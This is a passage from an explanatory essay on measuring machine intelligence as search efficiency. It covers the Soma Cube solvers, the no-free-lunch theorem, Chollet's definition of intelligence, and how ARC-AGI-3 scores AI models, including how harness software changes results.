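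1 + b* + (b*)² + … + (b*)⁶ = N

A search with exactly b* options at every step would generate N positions. Raising b* from 2 to 3 increases N from 127 to 1,093, which is a factor of 8.6, or a gap of 0.93 on the scale of K.

The reference was a simple program that places pieces at random and goes back when it gets stuck. This is better than blind guessing because it doesn't put two pieces in the same place. Kardeş and colleagues then added other strategies, such as filling the cube from one corner or building it up in layers. The largest improvements came from abandoning any position with a gap of one or two cells, since every piece has at least three, and from preparing lists of dead ends and of "landmarks", partly built cubes that lead to many solutions.

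Storing more landmarks shortens the search but makes the lists take longer to prepare. Suppose the preparation takes an hour and cuts the time per puzzle from a minute to a second. Someone who solves only one puzzle loses almost an hour, but someone who solves 62 or more spends less time in total. The landmarks can therefore look like a huge gain in efficiency or a loss, depending on whether anyone counts the preparation.

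The same question arises for any program that a person wrote. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks: producing ten million digits, each 0 or 1, with no two neighbours different, and producing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. The first has only two solutions, all 0s and all 1s, so solving it counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, but a few lines of code can solve it. Yudkowsky answered that the task seems easy because a human mind invents the short program without noticing the effort. K would give the program full credit for the programmer's effort unless the programmer's time were counted as part of the program's search.

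Having physical pieces also reduces the work a person must do to solve the puzzle. Kardeş and colleagues also wrote the Soma Cube as a logical formula with more than 150,000 clauses, which a person could not solve by reasoning through it. Someone handling the pieces never has to check whether two of them overlap, because solid objects can't.

### No free lunch

Strategies that work on the Soma Cube depend on facts about that puzzle. For example, abandoning a position because it has a two-cell gap would be a mistake if one of the pieces had two cells. The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this point. According to *Conservation of Information in Search*, which measures how much knowledge of a problem helps a searcher, the theorem states that all search methods that never repeat a try do equally well on average over all possible problems.

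To see why, suppose one person tries the lock's settings in order from 000, and another starts with the dates of common birthdays. Across all 1,000 possible combinations, each person needs one try for one combination, two tries for another, and so on, so both average 500.5 tries, the same as blind search without repeats. The second person does better only if owners tend to choose birthdays.

Adjusting the search in response to earlier tries doesn't help either. Suppose there are three boxes, each of which may or may not hold a prize, and all eight possible arrangements count equally. Finding one box empty then doesn't change the chance that another holds a prize. Whatever order someone opens the boxes in, even if they change it along the way, they find the first prize in the first box they open in four arrangements, in the second in two, and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement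 has no prize.

So if K uses costs averaged over all possible problems, every searcher that avoids repeats scores 0 against blind search without repeats. (Against blind search with repeats, they all score 0.30, simply because they remember what they have tried.) A positive K therefore reflects a match between the searcher and the problems in the test. *Conservation of Information in Search* measures such a match. With eight tries at a five-dial lock, the chance of success is 8 in 100,000. If you know that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the chance is 32 times higher, a gain of 5 bits. If you are wrongly told that every digit is odd and try only odd digits, you will never open the lock.

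The usual reply is that nobody faces all possible problems. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the theorem gives every problem the same weight, while the tasks that matter in our universe are a special selection. If each of 1,000 settings of a machine can be good or bad, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible machines, but the good settings form a single unbroken run in only about half a million of them. Real machines are often like these, since a setting next to a good one tends to be good too, so a searcher that looks near good settings will do well on them.

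This is a convincing defence of intelligence, because a searcher can be far better than chance on every problem anyone will ever meet. But it doesn't give K a meaning independent of the problems chosen for the test. Methods that keep moving to a better neighbour work well on smooth problems and badly on some others, such as choosing the best few measurements for sorting objects into classes. The test's designer still has to decide which kinds of structure to include, and in what proportions. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, and Chollet uses humans as the reference.

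### Skill, and what it took to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that skill on its own is weak evidence of intelligence. This is because developers can raise a program's skill by building in their own knowledge or by supplying so much training data that it covers nearly every situation. He gives the example of a program that looks up the closest match in a table of situations and their right responses. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, but it would fail at anything outside the table.

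Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For each task, the score is roughly

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

averaged over a chosen range of tasks. "Value" is how much the examiner cares about the task. The other terms come from the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program's information that the system had from the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, as a fraction of the same total. Generalization difficulty is the fraction that would still be missing if you had both the starting system and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

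Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long, and value and skill are both 1. A learner starts with 20 of those bits, receives 30 more in training, and faces a generalization difficulty of 0.5, so its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A system that starts with 60 bits and also receives 30 might face a difficulty of only 0.2, because it has less left to work out. It scores 0.2/(0.6 + 0.3) = 0.22, although it performs just as well in the end. The owner of the lock, who had the best K, already has the whole solution, so the generalization difficulty and the score are both 0.

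Chollet's definition deals with the owner better than K does, but it also divides by resources. Chollet counts only information, so he doesn't have to weigh processors against memory, and he gives a bit of built-in knowledge the same weight as a bit of learned knowledge. He leaves computing time, energy and risk as optional additions. The definition relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so, like universal intelligence, it can't be calculated exactly and depends on the choice of reference machine.

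Chollet takes the range of tasks and their values from human life. His argument starts from the "no free lunch" principle. If every intelligence suits some problems better than others, there is no universal intelligence to aim for, and human intelligence must be specialised too. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, struggle in three, and cannot do it in four.

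He concludes that a test should state its scope, and that human tasks are the only scope researchers can assess meaningfully at present. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second goes too far, since Hernández-Orallo tested programs on all 256 rules for a ring of cells without asking whether any of the rules mattered to people. However, such a test gives people no reason to care about the result.

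### The scoring of ARC-AGI-3

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests based on these ideas. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small video games for people and AI models. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the aim. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They assume only knowledge that people are thought to have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and bounce off each other.

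The foundation uses both kinds of reference searcher. It uses blind search to decide which games are hard enough. A player pressing buttons at random should beat a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, although easy opening levels may be exceptions. If we count whole attempts, anyone who beats such a level on the first try has a K of at least 4, whether they saw the solution at once or spent ten minutes on trial and error. To separate these cases, the foundation compares players with humans.

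Ten members of the public try each game. The baseline for a level is the number of actions taken by the upper-median player among those who completed it, for instance the third best of five. If h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the AI takes, the level score is (h/a)². An AI that takes 100 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 scores 1%. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An AI can get some extra credit for beating the baseline, but its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

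Squaring the ratio can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one AI completes the first three of five levels as efficiently as the human baseline and then gets stuck, while another completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline. The first scores 6/15, or 40%, and the second scores 25%. Without the squaring, the second would score 50% and rank higher. ARC Prize Foundation squares the ratio to penalise inefficient play more heavily. That is a sensible choice, but a reader who cares more about finishing could reasonably prefer the other ranking.

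"Humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, because the foundation sent a game back to its designers if fewer than two could finish it. A typical person wouldn't finish every game, and the baseline leaves out people who gave up. The test also excludes games that most machines could learn but most people couldn't.

Only actions that affect the game count against an AI's score. It can reason for hours, write programs and imagine thousands of moves between actions without losing marks. Tyler's exhaustive searcher would therefore lose no marks for searching if it first learned enough about the game to simulate it and then searched internally. The foundation does publish each run's monetary cost beside its score, so readers can also compare results with the resources used.

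The benchmark also measures less than Chollet's definition covers. Nobody knows how much relevant knowledge or practice a commercial AI model had beforehand, so the foundation keeps most of the games private and hopes that they are new to every model. Its earlier tests, which used static puzzles on coloured grids, were not. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used their number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although nobody had told it the code. The foundation considers this strong evidence that the puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

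### One model, two scores

The best AI models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. In the paper's April revision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first with 0.50%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks second with 0.40%. In the March version, Gemini ranked first with 0.37%.

In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model. On 3 September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two runs used different harnesses, the software through which a model receives information and acts. The lower score came from a harness that isn't built around any one company's models, and the foundation treats that score as the like-for-like figure. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage which information the model keeps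 available during the game.

A score of 62.7% could mean that Astra completed every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or that it matched the baseline on some levels and failed others. Changing the software around the model raised the score to 99.9%.

Memory is a plausible reason for such a large effect. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so a model that keeps every picture soon runs out of room. The ARC Prize Foundation had seen a similar effect before the launch, when researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its own past actions by writing short programs. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0.0% both times. The foundation concluded that harnesses built by people who have seen some of the games don't reliably help with others, and decided to exclude them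 from its official scores.

That rule makes sense for software that contains hints about the games, since the hints are the programmer's work. General memory software is a harder case. People use their own working memory when they take the test, and nobody counts it as outside help. If OpenAI's customers get the same memory features for all their work, it seems fair to count those features as part of the system. If OpenAI had tuned them for these games, they would be closer to a list of landmarks for the Soma Cube, and the comparison would omit the work done to prepare them.

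The two scores therefore belong to two different systems that share a model. The neutral harness is better for comparing different companies' models, although it may suit some models more than others. The harness with OpenAI's features is a better guide to what Astra can do with the software its makers designed. Neither score measures the model alone. Even under the foundation's original "no harness" rule, software carried each reply over to the next turn, and a model could use any tools that its developer ran unseen on its own servers. If a company moved its memory software onto those servers, it would count as part of the model in the official test.
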